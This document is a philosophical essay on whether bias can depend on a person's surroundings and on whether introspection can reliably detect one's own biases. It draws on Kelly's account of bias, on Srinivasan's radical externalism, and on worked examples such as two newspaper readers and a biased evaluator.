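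If Payne and colleagues are right, someone who asks how biased they are may be looking for a stable level that they don't have. But their model doesn't establish externalism, because in it surroundings affect bias by changing what comes to mind. In one of their examples, a Confederate monument that some students pass on the way to class temporarily activates racist associations. Those students then differ internally from students who took another route, so an internalist can say that the monument caused their bias without being part of it. Nora and Leo, by contrast, have read the same stories and drawn the same conclusion, so if only one of them is biased, the difference must lie in their towns.

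## Is a person with skewed surroundings biased, or only misled?

Nora thinks a third of the minority group's shops succeed, because her newspaper left out half of the successes. Leo read the same stories, drew the same conclusion and is right about his own town. Everyone can agree that the newspaper misled Nora. Externalists about bias, such as Kelly, can add that she is biased and Leo is not, because they think surroundings can be part of what makes someone biased. Internalists think Nora can't have a bias that Leo lacks, because the two are alike inside.

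### The argument from duplicates

The case of the two readers suggests an argument. This reconstruction relies on Kelly's definition of bias, but Kelly might choose other steps.

1. Nora and Leo have the same internal states, with the same causal relations among them.
2. Nora's judgements about the group systematically depart from the truth, while Leo's do not.
3. Truth is a genuine norm for such judgements.
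4. A person is biased if, and only if, they systematically depart from a genuine norm or are disposed to do so.
5. Leo does not depart from any other relevant norm.
6. So Nora is biased and Leo is not (from 2 to 5).
7. So two people with the same internal states can differ in their biases (from 1 and 6), and externalism is true.

A strict reader might object to step 1 because Nora's thoughts are about her town and Leo's are about his. But any two people in different places differ in this way, so the difference can hardly explain why one of them is biased. Step 4 is stricter than Kelly's account, which allows marginal exceptions. Step 4 would count someone who always says "girdle" for "Gödel" as biased, but the argument needs it only for judgements that regularly run against a group, where the everyday word "biased" fits much better.

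Step 2 requires more than a wrong answer. In the introduction to his book, Kelly explains what "systematic" means by comparing three archers. One usually hits the target, another misses in all directions, and the third has a hitch in his form that makes him miss low and to the left. Kelly thinks a biased person is like the third archer. But the fault lies in how that archer shoots, whereas Nora is more like an archer with perfect form who shoots in a steady crosswind he can't feel. His arrows all land to the left, but he would hit the target in a sheltered field. Many people would blame the wind for his misses rather than call him biased.

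An externalist can reply that the archer in the wind still has a disposition to miss, because some dispositions depend on surroundings. A locksmith who changes a lock takes away the old key's power to open the door without changing the key. In the same way, Nora may be disposed to underestimate the group as long as she depends on her newspaper.

If dispositions count, a person can be biased and still reach a correct estimate. Suppose a newspaper in a third town has 5 successes and 10 failures to report. It prints every failure but tosses a coin before printing each success, and by luck it prints all five. Mia reads the same 15 stories as Nora and Leo, and her estimate is correct. But the newspaper tends to leave out successes, so she would underestimate most other groups she read about there, and an externalist can call her biased for that reason.

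Kelly's earlier work with Sarah McGrath fits externalism less easily. According to Ballantyne and Dunning, Kelly and McGrath argue that bias depends mainly on the process, not the outcome, and Nora and Leo seem to follow the same process. The externalist can answer that the process includes how the stories reached them, just as a poll is biased if the pollster calls only people with landlines, even if the arithmetic is perfect.

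Statisticians already call a method biased if it tends to overestimate or underestimate the true value, and Kelly treats this as a special case of his account. Using the share of successes in the stories as an estimate is a biased method in Nora's town and an unbiased one in Leo's, although the arithmetic is the same. Externalism about methods is therefore hardly controversial, but the step from a biased method to a biased person needs defending. Someone who trusts a bathroom scale that adds two kilograms will overestimate their weight every morning, but we would normally call only the scale biased.

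### When reason requires a bias

Suppose the argument works. Nora's evidence supports an estimate of 33 percent, so that is what she should rationally believe. If she guessed 50 percent, she would be right but have no reason for her guess. Kelly accepts this kind of consequence. He claims that rationality can sometimes require a person to be biased, and that the person could then escape bias only by becoming irrational. He means "biased" in its pejorative sense.

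Nora may be able to avoid error by being less definite, though Kelly's claim seems to exclude this. If she treats the 15 shops as a random sample, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the group's success rate runs from about 15 to 58 percent. This range includes the true rate, so she makes no mistake if she reports only the range. But this works only while she has little evidence. If the group had 2,000 members and she read 1,500 stories with the same proportion of successes, the range would shrink to between 31 and 36 percent, which excludes the true rate, so good reasoning would lead her to a definite error.

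She could also ask the editor how the newspaper chooses its stories. If she could easily find out, rationality might require her to ask, and the answer would remove the bias. So Kelly's claim is best read as being about what a person should believe on their current evidence, and it doesn't imply that a rational person must stay biased.

In his book, Kelly argues that morality also sometimes requires bias. The idea is more familiar in ethics. Antony describes a lifeboat with one free place and two people in the water, a stranger and someone you love. Many people think you may save the person you love, even though this isn't impartial. A parent who cared no more for their own child than for any other would be a bad parent.

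But perhaps a parent who favors their child isn't breaking the norm of impartiality, because that norm doesn't apply to them. Public Discourse gives the example of Ms. Guided, whose impartial deliberation at a swimming pool seems callous because she has a special obligation to a child in danger. If she were a lifeguard hired to protect everyone equally, the same choice would seem tragic but not callous. Her role appears to determine which norm applies. If Nora's evidence similarly determines which norm applies to her, she has no duty to believe the truth when her evidence points elsewhere, and she would be rational, mistaken and unbiased. Rationality can require bias only if both norms apply to Nora at once and she has to break one to follow the other.

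### The case for "only misled"

A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that someone who bases their beliefs on the evidence is not biased, even if the evidence is misleading. People who long ago believed that the sun goes around the earth were following the evidence they had. Someone trapped in the simulated world of the film The Matrix is also following the evidence when they believe they are walking down a real street. The reviewer thinks it is obvious that neither is biased, though both are mistaken.

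The reviewer explains this by distinguishing the aim of belief from the norm for it. The aim is truth, and the norm is to pursue truth responsibly by believing what the evidence supports. Similarly, doctors aim to cure their patients, but a doctor who gives the best available treatment has done what the job requires even if the patient dies. This objection is compatible with most of Kelly's account. Bias in the pejorative sense may still be a systematic departure from a genuine norm, but truth isn't such a norm, so step 3 of the argument is false.

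Internalism about bias doesn't follow from this alone, because we also need to know what a person's evidence is. In *Internalism Defended* (2001), Feldman and Conee hold that two people who are exactly alike mentally are justified in holding the same beliefs to the same extent. If the norm is to believe what one is justified in believing, Nora and Leo cannot differ in how well they comply with it, so neither can have a bias in belief that the other lacks.

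Some philosophers instead count only what a person knows as evidence. Nobody can know something false, so if Nora's newspaper had invented its stories of failure and Leo's had not, Leo would have evidence that she lacked. But every story Nora read is true. She can know each of the 15 facts just as Leo does, so the internalist can still explain her case on this view.

The reviewer's examples differ from Nora's case in a way that matters for Kelly. Being wrong about the sun is one false belief, not a tendency. The person in the Matrix has countless false beliefs, but they don't run in any particular direction or favor anyone, much like the shots of the archer who misses everywhere. Nora's mistakes all count against one group. So even if the reviewer is right that nobody in these examples is biased, Nora may still be.

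Internalists would do better with an example in which the errors all go the same way. Suppose a website leaves out half of Lisbon's sunny days, and a reader concludes that Lisbon is gloomy. The reader would make the same mistake month after month, but it would be strange to accuse them of a bias against Lisbon. We would say that the website had misinformed them. Nora's reasoning is no worse than this reader's. If she seems more biased, it is probably because she is underrating people, and because those people belong to a minority group.

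Internalists can also point out that Nora would presumably change her estimate if she learned what her newspaper leaves out. Prejudiced people often resist such corrections, and this resistance would be a fault in them whatever their surroundings. Kelly can answer that a bias doesn't have to resist correction, since a hiring manager who drops a prejudice as soon as someone points it out was still prejudiced before then.

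### Being excused and being right

Kelly can also say that calling Nora biased does not mean blaming her. Srinivasan draws a similar distinction in *Radical Externalism* (2020) to defend externalism about justification, the view that surroundings can affect whether a belief is justified. In one of her examples, Radha, a woman in rural India whose husband beats her, believes that she deserves it. Everyone she trusts agrees, and she has thought hard about it. Srinivasan judges that Radha's belief is excused but not justified, because a misogynistic illusion has cut her off from moral reality. An externalist about bias could say that Nora, too, has an excuse for a real failing.

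Srinivasan thinks that two other characters have justified beliefs despite their bad surroundings. Nour, a British woman of Arab descent, has dinner at a friend's home and comes away feeling that the friend's father is racist. He is, and although she can't say why she feels this, she has unconsciously picked up on subtle signs that she reads reliably. Charles, a new fellow at an Oxford college who comes from a working-class family, notices several classist incidents there. The head of the college, who has a similar background, assures him that he is being oversensitive, but Charles goes on believing what he saw.

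These cases closely resemble older ones that philosophers have used against externalism. Radha is like a brain in a vat that has normal experiences but false beliefs about having a body. Many philosophers find it obvious that the brain's beliefs are justified, since it is doing as well as anyone could. Nour is like a man with reliable clairvoyance who has no reason to think he has it, and Charles is like a museum visitor who ignores an attendant's false warning about the lighting. In the older cases, people tend to side with internalists.

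A review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews has a similar example. Truenorth has an inherited sense of direction but no evidence that he has it. Blindfolded at a party and spun around, he points north ten times out of ten without hearing the results. The reviewer maintains that he doesn't know he is pointing north. But Truenorth is in much the same position as Nour, and anyone who judges them differently needs to explain why. Srinivasan's explanation is that when a case involves oppression, people care less about how well someone is doing from their own perspective and more about how their beliefs relate to a system that distorts the truth. This would also explain why it is easier to see a bias in Nora than in the reader who thinks Lisbon is gloomy.

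This helps externalists about bias less than it first appears to. Srinivasan challenges the view that justification depends only on facts a person can introspect, but explicitly exempts Feldman and Conee's version of internalism, which ties justification to mental states whether or not a person can introspect them. An internalist about bias can therefore keep that version, which suits them best.

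Radha's case also can't serve the same purpose as Nora's, because Radha has no duplicate whose belief is true. In no surroundings does a wife deserve to be beaten. An internalist might add that Radha could in principle have worked this out by moral reflection alone, in which case her fault is internal. Srinivasan discusses a reply of this kind, which is open to philosophers who think we can know some moral truths by reason alone.

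Nour could have an internal duplicate in a society where the signs she responds to show that a host is shy, not racist. The duplicate would keep suspecting innocent people of racism. On Kelly's account, she would be biased against them, while Nour is simply perceptive. This pair seems to support externalism better than Nora and Leo do, because the suspicion comes from the duplicate's own way of reading people, and we would ordinarily call it a bias. Internalists can say that both women have the same tendency, which happens to lead to mistakes in only one society. But they then have to say either that the duplicate is not biased or that Nour is biased too, and both claims are somewhat uncomfortable.

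Relying on this parallel creates a problem for Kelly. Srinivasan thinks that bad surroundings can leave a careful thinker without justification. If that applied to Nora, her estimate would be unjustified and would no longer be a clear example of rationality requiring bias. Kelly needs her to reason impeccably and to count as rational for doing so. He could separate being rational from being justified, but then he and Srinivasan would be defending rather different views.

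### Where the fault lies

Johnson and Antony also emphasize the environment, but their examples do not all support the same conclusion. Our visual system assumes that light comes from above, while Johnson's deep-sea creatures would assume that it comes from below. The example doesn't test externalism, because the creatures' visual systems would differ from ours.

To test whether the environment is part of the bias, we would have to move the same visual system to a different environment. Imagine a human diver near a glowing crack in the sea floor who sees bumps as dents because the light comes from below. On Johnson's functional account, the diver's bias is the assumption that light comes from above, which the diver also had on the surface, where it was accurate. If we instead count systematic departures from the truth as bias, the diver has a bias near the crack that they lacked on the surface.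 The example favors externalism only for someone who already accepts truth as the relevant norm.

Antony says explicitly that the bias itself stays the same. She compares it to a bent coin, which is harmless to use in a magic show but dishonest to use in a bet with people who think it is fair. She argues that good and bad biases can come from the same natural dispositions, so we can't tell them apart by their origins. For example, people readily accept that ticks carry Lyme disease, although only a tiny fraction of ticks do. Generalizing from a few striking cases is often efficient, but when a few members of an unfamiliar religion commit a crime, it can lead people to form a belief about everyone in that religion.

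Antony applies the same idea to love. She thinks parents would do nothing wrong by favoring their own children if every child had good schools, health care and safety, but that the same favoritism is morally unjustifiable where other children lack these things. Her remedy is to change society, not to ask parents to love their children less. A parent in the fair society and a parent in the unfair one could be internal duplicates, so Antony's position is externalist about whether a bias is *bad* but compatible with internalism about who has it. Kelly reserves the pejorative sense of "bias" for departures from genuine norms, so he could say that only one of the two parents is biased in that sense.

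Dr. R, who selects students by test scores alone, is Johnson's best case for calling the person biased. Suppose test preparation adds 40 points to a score, and most men can get it but most women can't. A man and a woman of equal ability would both score 680 without preparation. He prepares and scores 720, she doesn't and scores 680, and Dr. R admits everyone above 700.

Judging ability by the scores would lead Dr. R to underrate the woman by 40 points compared with the man, and to do the same to most women, which is much like Nora's error. But if preparation makes students readier for the course, and Dr. R wants to judge readiness, the judgement is accurate. Anyone who still calls it biased has to appeal to a norm of fairness, such as giving equally able people an equal chance. Dr. R's case can therefore support externalism even if truth isn't a genuine norm for belief, as long as fairness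 is a genuine norm for admissions.

An internalist can say that the admissions policy is biased and Dr. R isn't. On Kelly's view, this is not a real alternative, because people, policies and tests can all be biased and none of these is more fundamental than the rest. But it doesn't follow that a biased policy makes everyone who uses it biased. Dr. R looks worse than the owner of the faulty scale partly because we assume that an evaluator ought to know who gets to prepare. An evaluator who knows about the unequal access and does nothing differs internally from one who has never heard of it. To test externalism fairly, we should imagine a Dr. R who had no way of finding out. It is less clear that this person is biased.

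### What turns on the norm

So far, the verdict has changed with the norm. For a more direct example, suppose that Nora and Leo both lend money to shopkeepers, but only to those whose shops have at least an even chance of succeeding. Both refuse to lend to the minority group. They know that other shops in both towns succeed half the time.

| Norm | Nora | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Believe what your evidence supports | Complies | Complies |
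| Do what has the highest expected value from your own point of view | Complies | Complies |
| Believe what is true | Departs | Complies |
| Treat applicants with equal prospects equally | Departs | Complies |

Internal duplicates have the same point of view, so they can't differ on a norm that refers only to how things look from there. They can differ on a norm that refers to how things are. Externalism is true if at least one norm of the latter kind is genuine and a person who systematically departs from it thereby counts as biased. (One might also think it unfair to judge any shopkeeper by their group's average. Both lenders break *that* norm, so it does not separate them.)

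Kelly appeals to norms of both kinds. He understands many cognitive biases as tendencies to depart from truth or accuracy, and many biases in behavior as tendencies to depart from maximizing expected value. His example of a bias in behavior is status quo bias, the tendency to favor keeping things as they are even when other options are equally good or better. Kelly says many theorists take expected value to mean value from the agent's point of view. If they are right, even an externalist should agree that duplicates have the same status quo bias.

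One reason to think truth is a genuine norm for belief is that we call false beliefs incorrect however good the evidence for them was. We also expect people to give up a belief once they learn it is false. One reason to doubt it is that people can follow the instruction to believe what is true only by following their evidence. That is a good reason not to blame Nora, but a weaker reason to deny that she has fallen short of anything, because we often judge things by standards that nobody could have used as a guide. For example, if an investor follows excellent advice and the company she invests in goes bankrupt, she has made a bad investment even though it wasn't foolish to make it.

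The lending case is harder for internalists. Half of the shopkeepers Nora turns away would have succeeded, and they have the same prospects as people she lends to. They could reasonably complain of biased treatment whatever she had read. Whether they could also complain that Nora herself is biased depends on whether their unequal treatment reflects on her or only on her newspaper.

### How much of the dispute is about words?

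One way to tell whether the two sides disagree only about the word "biased" is to describe Nora without it and see whether any disagreement remains. Both sides can agree that she reasoned well on the evidence she had, that her estimate is 17 percentage points too low, and that her newspaper will keep misleading her in the same direction. They can also agree that nobody should rely on her estimate and that she doesn't deserve blame for it.

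According to a popular view, normative words have hidden parameters that the speaker's context sets. "Tall" works somewhat like this, since a person can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. If "biased" has a hidden parameter for a norm, then "Nora is biased" can be true when a bank is auditing her loans and false when a friend is defending her character, and the bank and the friend need not disagree. Bradley, in *Context-sensitive epistemic justification* (2025), argues that much of the corresponding debate about justification dissolves in this way.

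The answer can also depend on how "bias" is defined. Loaiza (2025), in *Sesgo implícito, externalismo y segunda persona*, argues that research with the Implicit Association Test identifies having an implicit bias with having a conceptual association. Using the word that way makes internalism nearly true by definition, at least about implicit bias. Applying the technical definition from statistics to people would do the same for externalism.

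The disagreement is about criticism as well as words. Kelly says that rationality can require bias in the *pejorative* sense, which means that a person can do everything reason asks and still deserve a negative evaluation as a thinker. Without the word "pejorative", his claim would be only that good evidence can consistently mislead a careful person in one direction, which the critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews would accept. People who agree on all the other facts about Nora can still disagree about whether she deserves a negative evaluation.

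Kelly could weaken his claim and say that Nora is biased only in the non-pejorative sense in which a coin can be. Berker would object, since he denies that "bias" has such a sense. *In Defense of Bias* disputes his suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a mistake, and statisticians' use of it makes Kelly's position here quite plausible. But weakening the claim would give up what is surprising about the thesis. Externalists can easily show that surroundings can make someone biased in *some* sense, but that dispute looks largely verbal. The substantive question is whether surroundings can make a careful thinker deserve criticism, and the duplicates argument doesn't settle it because step 3 assumes that truth is a genuine norm.

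### Many biases, or only some?

Externalism does not settle how many biases depend on the environment. The table sorts five familiar ones by whether the same person, with the same inner tendency, could stop being biased just because their surroundings were different. For this purpose, we grant the externalist that truth is a genuine norm.

| Bias | What goes wrong | Could different surroundings remove it? |
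|---|---|---|
| Status quo bias | The person passes up options that are better from their own point of view | No |
| Wishful thinking | The person believes what they want to be true | No, though they may sometimes be right by luck |
| Essentialist stereotyping | The person thinks a hidden group nature explains how members behave | Only if the group had such a nature |
| Perceptual stereotyping | The person sees individuals according to a pattern that doesn't hold | Yes, if the pattern held |
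| Judging frequency by ease of recall | The person overestimates whatever comes to mind easily | Largely, if common things came to mind most easily |

Wishful thinking belongs near the top because, whatever the world is like, it breaks the norm of following the evidence. Antony also makes an exception for it. She says other biases can turn out to be valuable because they help people find out what is true, but nothing in the world constrains a preference for the conclusion one wants. She therefore thinks tobacco companies should not pay for research on smoking.

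In *The (Dis)unity of psychological (social) bias*, Johnson (2024) distinguishes two kinds of stereotyping that can lead someone from "this is a man" to "he is dangerous". A perceptual bias relies on statistical regularities, while an essentialist bias relies on the assumption that men have some inner nature that makes them dangerous. Johnson proposes that the first is warranted only when the regularities hold, and the second only when the assumption is true. Meeting these conditions may not be enough to make a bias fair, because a person who reacts to a real statistical pattern can still wrong the individual in front of them.

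When people judge how common something is by how easily they recall it, their errors can come from both their surroundings and their own memory. Johnson contrasts the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who studied such shortcuts as sources of systematic error, with Gerd Gigerenzer, who sees them as fast methods that often work well in the environments people face. Both can be right, since the shortcut works where memorable things are common and fails where rare disasters fill the news. But a vivid event may stay in mind longer than a dull one even if the news is balanced, and part of the error would then remain in any surroundings.

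So even with truth as a norm, only two of these five biases depend heavily on where a person is, and one of those only in part. If the only norm for belief is to follow the evidence, and evidence lies in the mind, none of them do. These examples count against treating Nora as typical, though five are too few to show what proportion of all biases depend on surroundings. Mr. T, who believes that women are by nature worse at abstract thought, would be wrong about them in any town. Someone who mistakes a phone for a weapon when a man is holding it, after years of watching violent films, might be quick to see real danger in a place that was like the films.

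## Does it follow that introspection must be unreliable?

Suppose the externalists are right, so that Nora is biased against the minority shopkeepers in her town, while Leo, who is exactly like her inside, has no bias against those in his. When they introspect, both find the same 15 newspaper stories, the same arithmetic and no ill will, and each concludes, "I'm not biased about this." Only Leo is right, and neither could have discovered whether they were biased by introspecting more carefully.

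Kelly makes the much more general claim that introspection is a highly unreliable way to tell whether we are biased. He thinks this isn't just a contingent fact about human psychology, because "even God could not have made us" highly reliable at it. The claim doesn't depend on whether God exists. An all-powerful being could do anything possible, so whatever it could not do is impossible. Most people can't remember 50 digits after hearing them once. A better brain would fix that, but Kelly thinks no better brain would make introspection a highly reliable way to detect our biases.

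His wording covers both the claim that introspection would be *highly unreliable* in any possible creature and the weaker claim that it could not be *highly reliable*. A creature whose self-checks were right three times in four would arguably refute only the first claim.

### What the claim rests on

Kelly probably didn't start from externalism, although it looks like the natural premise. The publisher's summary of Kelly's 2022 book includes the claim about God among its radical conclusions and doesn't mention externalism. In the same year, Kelly and Sarah McGrath wrote that, on the most natural view, a person moved to a very different world would keep the same biases. Kelly's paper defending externalism came three years later.

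In the book's chapter on the bias blind spot, Kelly asks whether the unreliability of introspection is contingent. The question comes between a discussion of why we tend to see people who disagree with us as biased and Kelly's use of the perspectival account to explain the blind spot. This placement suggests an argument that doesn't mention surroundings. People can introspect their thoughts and reasons, but they must rely on their own views to judge whether these meet a norm. Even if God gave them a perfect view of their own thoughts, the problem would remain, because the information they lack is not about their thoughts.

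Kelly also holds that biases are dispositions that many different inner arrangements can produce. If so, there may be no single feeling or kind of thought that all biased people share and that God could have taught everyone to look for.

An example from the book, described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, shows how little introspection may reveal. Kelly imagines two people who believe, without evidence, that pit bulls are dangerous, which is true in the example. One of them is simply biased. The other has an innate belief, because evolution favored people who were disposed to have it, and Kelly argues that it is no accident that this person is right. If they looked inward, both might find only a confident belief with nothing to support it, even though their beliefs have different origins. The reviewer thinks that being right in this way isn't enough for knowledge, but can still agree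 that introspection would not reveal the difference.

These considerations suggest that introspection alone isn't enough to establish whether one is biased, but they don't yet show how often people who rely on it will be wrong. Externalism explains more directly how such errors can arise, because it implies that two people can have the same thoughts even though only one of them is biased.

### How many duplicates must be wrong?

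The conclusion "I'm not biased" is itself an inner state, so internal duplicates must share it. If one of them is biased and the other isn't, one of their verdicts is wrong. So if externalism is true, introspection can't be infallible, in the sense of giving the right answer whatever a person's surroundings are like. (Critics who deny that truth is a genuine norm for belief can reject the example of Nora and Leo, since both of them follow their evidence.)

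But a fallible method can still be very reliable. Eyesight sometimes fails, but most people can count the chairs in a room. To find out how often introspection would fail, we need to know the share *p* of people with a given inner state who are biased. If they all conclude that they are unbiased, a share *p* of them will be wrong, and if they all conclude that they are biased, the share will be 1 − *p*.

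It doesn't help if the same inner state leads to different verdicts by chance. Suppose each person has a probability *q* of concluding that they are biased. The expected share of wrong verdicts is then

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*.

As *q* rises from 0 to 1, this changes linearly from *p* to 1 − *p*, so it is never lower than min(*p*, 1 − *p*). The table applies this to 1,000 internal duplicates.

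| Share who are biased | Everyone's verdict | Wrong verdicts | Accuracy | Biased people who notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | "I'm not biased" | 400 | 60 percent | 0 of 400 |
| 40 percent | "I'm biased" | 600 | 40 percent | 400 of 400 |
| 2 percent | "I'm not biased" | 20 | 98 percent | 0 of 20 |
| 2 percent | "I'm biased" | 980 | 2 percent | 20 of 20 |

If 40 percent of people with the same inner state are biased, any verdict based on that state will be wrong at least 40 percent of the time, and it seems fair to call introspection unreliable. If only 2 percent are biased, the error rate can be as low as 2 percent. Externalism is true in both cases, so Kelly would need a further premise about how much people's surroundings vary to conclude that introspection is unreliable.

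The error rate in the third row is low only because few people are biased. Everyone concludes that they are unbiased, so all 20 biased people miss their bias. Catching them would require everyone to conclude that they were biased, which would produce 980 false alarms. If verdicts were left to chance, a biased person and an unbiased one would have the same probability *q* of concluding that they were biased. So introspection can't separate biased people from their unbiased duplicates, however common the bias is. If a "detector" must be able to separate them, Kelly is right about duplicates, and not even God could change this.

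But most people are not duplicates of one another, and their inner states may carry information about their surroundings. Suppose 1,000 people each rely on a local newspaper, and 220 of them have one that is skewed like Nora's. Some readers feel uneasy about what they read, perhaps because they keep passing busy shops that never appear in the news. Suppose 140 of the 200 uneasy readers have a skewed newspaper, as do 80 of the other 800. If the uneasy readers conclude that they are biased and the others conclude that they aren't, 86 percent of all the readers are right, and 140 of the 220 biased readers notice their bias.

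If the unease had nothing to do with the newspapers, 22 percent of each group would have a skewed newspaper. Everyone's most accurate verdict would then be "I'm not biased", which would be right 78 percent of the time but detect no biases. How useful it is to look inward therefore depends on how well people's surroundings leave traces in their minds. We stipulated that Nora and Leo were alike, but a real reader who had lived in Nora's town for years would probably have met a few successful shopkeepers.

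The argument from duplicates also doesn't cover biases that people would have in almost any surroundings. Wishful thinking and status quo bias are plausible examples. Externalism gives no reason to expect introspection to miss these, so the claim that introspection is unreliable about biases in general needs other support.

### Can one know one's own thoughts?

Philosophers had a similar debate about the contents of thoughts. If Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth example shows that the content of a person's thoughts about "water" depends on the liquid around them, it may seem that people have to study chemistry to know what they are thinking. In *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989), Paul Boghossian argued that this is a serious difficulty, because a thought's content would depend on how the thought is related to the world, and we don't usually learn how a thing is related to other things by inspecting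 it alone. For example, you can't discover what a coin is worth just by examining the metal, because its value depends on what people will give in exchange for it.

Boghossian assumed that people know their own thoughts and argued that philosophers have trouble explaining how. In one of his arguments, someone unknowingly moves between Earth and Twin Earth, staying long enough each time for their thoughts to change. If this person later learns about the moves, they can't say which liquid they were thinking about last year. They seem to have forgotten nothing, which suggests that they didn't know at the time either.

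Similarly, suppose Nora unknowingly moves back and forth between her town and Leo's, reading the same 15 stories in each. If she later learns about the moves, she won't be able to tell which weeks she was biased, even if she remembers every thought she had.

Tyler Burge had already proposed an answer to the problem about thoughts in *Individualism and Self-Knowledge* (1988). A person cannot judge "I am thinking that water is wet" without thinking that water is wet, so making the judgement makes it true. Burge calls such judgements self-verifying. The duplicate on Twin Earth makes a different judgement, about the other liquid, and it is also true. Whatever gives the first thought its content gives the same content to the judgement about it, so moving someone to another planet cannot create a mismatch between them.

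Burge's argument doesn't extend to bias. Nora can judge, "I am thinking that a third of these shops succeed," and be right for Burge's reason. But "I am thinking this without bias" does not become true because she thinks it. The duplicates in Putnam's example are both right when they report their thoughts, whereas only Leo is right when he and Nora report on their biases. Boghossian objected that many judgements about one's own mind are not self-verifying. A person can judge that they are afraid of something without being afraid of it. A bias is even less like Burge's examples, because it is a tendency rather than a thought someone is having now.

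Burge's comparison between knowing one's thoughts and perceiving the world might still help Leo. We can know by looking that there is a table in front of us without first proving that our eyes are working normally. In the same way, perhaps Leo can know that he is unbiased without investigating his newspaper, as long as skewed newspapers are rare. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a related suggestion about disagreement. Kelly thinks that an unbiased person will generally be in a stronger position to resist doubt than a biased person who seems just as sure. The reviewer answers that this makes the unbiased person more reliable but no more rational. Neither suggestion would help Nora, who is as confident as Leo and cannot tell that she is the one who lacks knowledge.

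The older debate also gives a reason not to draw conclusions about access too quickly. Gertler (2015) explains in *Internalism, Externalism, and Accessibilism* that philosophers use "internalism" both for the view that something is fixed by factors inside the thinker and for the view that the thinker has access to it. The debate about content uses the word in the first sense, but many of its arguments concern the second. Gertler thinks this is a mistake and that the debate should be about whether external factors matter to the rational relations between a person's thoughts, such as whether one thought supports another. It would then no longer count against externalists that people know their thoughts, or against internalists that people sometimes don't.

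A bias, too, can be internal yet inaccessible to introspection. The assumption that light comes from above is part of our visual system, but Johnson points out that we know about it from vision science, not introspection.

A bias can also depend on something external and still be easy to recognize. According to Kishore's review of the book, Kelly discusses someone who is sure that a defendant is guilty because they saw the crime. This certainty doesn't make them a biased witness, but it means that they wouldn't be an unbiased juror. Their state of mind is the same in both roles, and they can tell when it is a problem because they know which role they have. Kishore objects that such a person could set their certainty aside and follow the evidence presented in court. Even if Kishore is right, the person needs no special insight to see why others would worry. But they do need to know their role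 as well as their state of mind, and introspection reveals only the latter.

### What could God have done?

The share *p* of biased people is a fact about the world, so an all-powerful creator could presumably choose it. The simplest plan would be to create people who have no biases and always conclude that they have none. They would always be right, which would refute Kelly's claim if it were about accuracy alone. But their accuracy wouldn't show that they could detect a bias, just as a smoke alarm without a battery isn't a good detector merely because it gives no wrong answers in a house that never has a fire.

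A better plan would be to allow some biases and give people a warning. Suppose people feel a slight tingling whenever their surroundings skew a judgement they make, and never otherwise. Everyone could then notice every such bias with no false alarms. This is compatible with externalism, which requires only that duplicates with different biases be *possible*. Someone could in principle feel the tingling in fair surroundings, but God makes sure that nobody ever does.

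Kelly could reply that these people don't detect their biases *by introspection*. Someone whose knee aches before rain can introspect the ache but has to infer the rain, and people in this world would likewise introspect the tingling and infer the bias. Whether this counts as introspection depends on how strictly we define the term. On a restrictive account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, introspection has to detect its object directly, so the tingling is not enough. But on that definition, no one could introspect a bias that consists partly in facts about a newspaper, and Kelly's claim about such biases is close to being true by definition.

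Biases that lie entirely in the head pose a harder problem for Kelly. Someone waiting for a medical result might decide, on very little evidence, that it will be good. A moment later they examine this belief and their reasons for it, see that they believed it because they wanted to, and give it up. Introspection reaches very recent thoughts, so "I was biased just now" could be an introspective judgement, and in this case it is correct. People sometimes manage this, and it is hard to see why God could not have made people who manage it nearly every time. The perspectival account doesn't rule this out, because it explains why people judge the opinions they still hold to be unbiased, and this person has just given one up.

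The most promising reply is that this person succeeded because they judge evidence well. They learned by introspection what they believed and why, but not that their reasons were poor. Similarly, when you check a sum in your head, you may be able to introspect that you carried a 1, but you need arithmetic to know whether you should have.

With this reply, Kelly can defend the necessary truth that no creature can compare its thinking with a standard unless it has some grasp of the standard, which attending to its own thoughts doesn't provide. But this claim is less surprising. Nobody would call introspection an *unreliable* way to check sums just because it has to be combined with arithmetic. Its reliability depends on how well the combination works, and God could have made us much better at judging evidence.

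The philosopher Daniel Greco raises possibilities of his own in *Introspecting bias*, a 2025 commentary on Kelly's book. Kelly responds in *In Defense of Bias* by clarifying his claims about introspection and arguing that they are consistent with what Greco describes. But a claim that is consistent with more possibilities rules out fewer of them. If Kelly's claims allowed for people who usually caught their own biases by combining introspection with good judgement, for example, we could learn little from them about how far a person can trust a careful self-examination.

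Kelly also accepts, in response to Greco, that the credibility of his claims depends in some ways on further empirical research. This can be true even of his claim about what God could not have done, because people can need research to discover a necessary truth. Chemists had to find out that water is H₂O, and many philosophers think that water could not have been anything else. The research may also matter more to Kelly's other claims, such as his explanation of the blind spot.

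Whether introspection fails often would certainly matter to the argument from duplicates. To find out, we would have to know how many human biases depend on surroundings, how often people with similar thoughts live in surroundings that differ in the relevant way, and whether they tend to feel any difference. The experiments on self-reports can't answer these questions, because the researchers looked for tendencies inside people. New experiments could, but only for human beings in the world as it is, so they might show that introspection is unreliable for us without showing that it had to be.

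### Patterns across many decisions

Introspection has limits even if internalists are right and every bias lies in the head. Toribio writes in *Accessibility, implicit bias, and epistemic justification* that recent evidence suggests we may typically lack conscious access to where our implicit attitudes come from and how they affect our beliefs. Ms. O has this problem, since she doesn't know why Mary seems unsuitable to her. The problem seems contingent, because God could have let her see what leads her from "woman" to "unsuitable".

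A chess player can know about every move they make and still not notice a habit of bringing the queen out early. The player may bring the queen out in one game to threaten a bishop and in another to defend a pawn, without ever thinking, "I should get my queen out early." Each reason may be good, and the player may be fully aware of it, so a clearer view of each thought would not reveal the habit. Someone would have to compare the games to notice it.

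Biased decisions can have the same structure. Suppose an evaluator considers 100 men and 100 women who are all equally good borderline candidates, and admits 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The evaluator has an honest and sensible reason for each decision, such as one man's excellent reference or one woman's rather vague statement. But assuming that being a woman never helped anyone, 20 of the 60 rejected women would have been admitted if the evaluator had treated women as favorably as men, so being a woman made the difference in a third of those rejections.

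If nothing in the evaluator's thoughts distinguishes those 20 rejections from the rest, the earlier calculation applies, with *p* equal to one third. However the evaluator judges each rejection by introspection, at least a third of the verdicts will be wrong on average. The most accurate policy is to judge every rejection fair, which catches none of the 20. This time the argument has no premise about the evaluator's surroundings.

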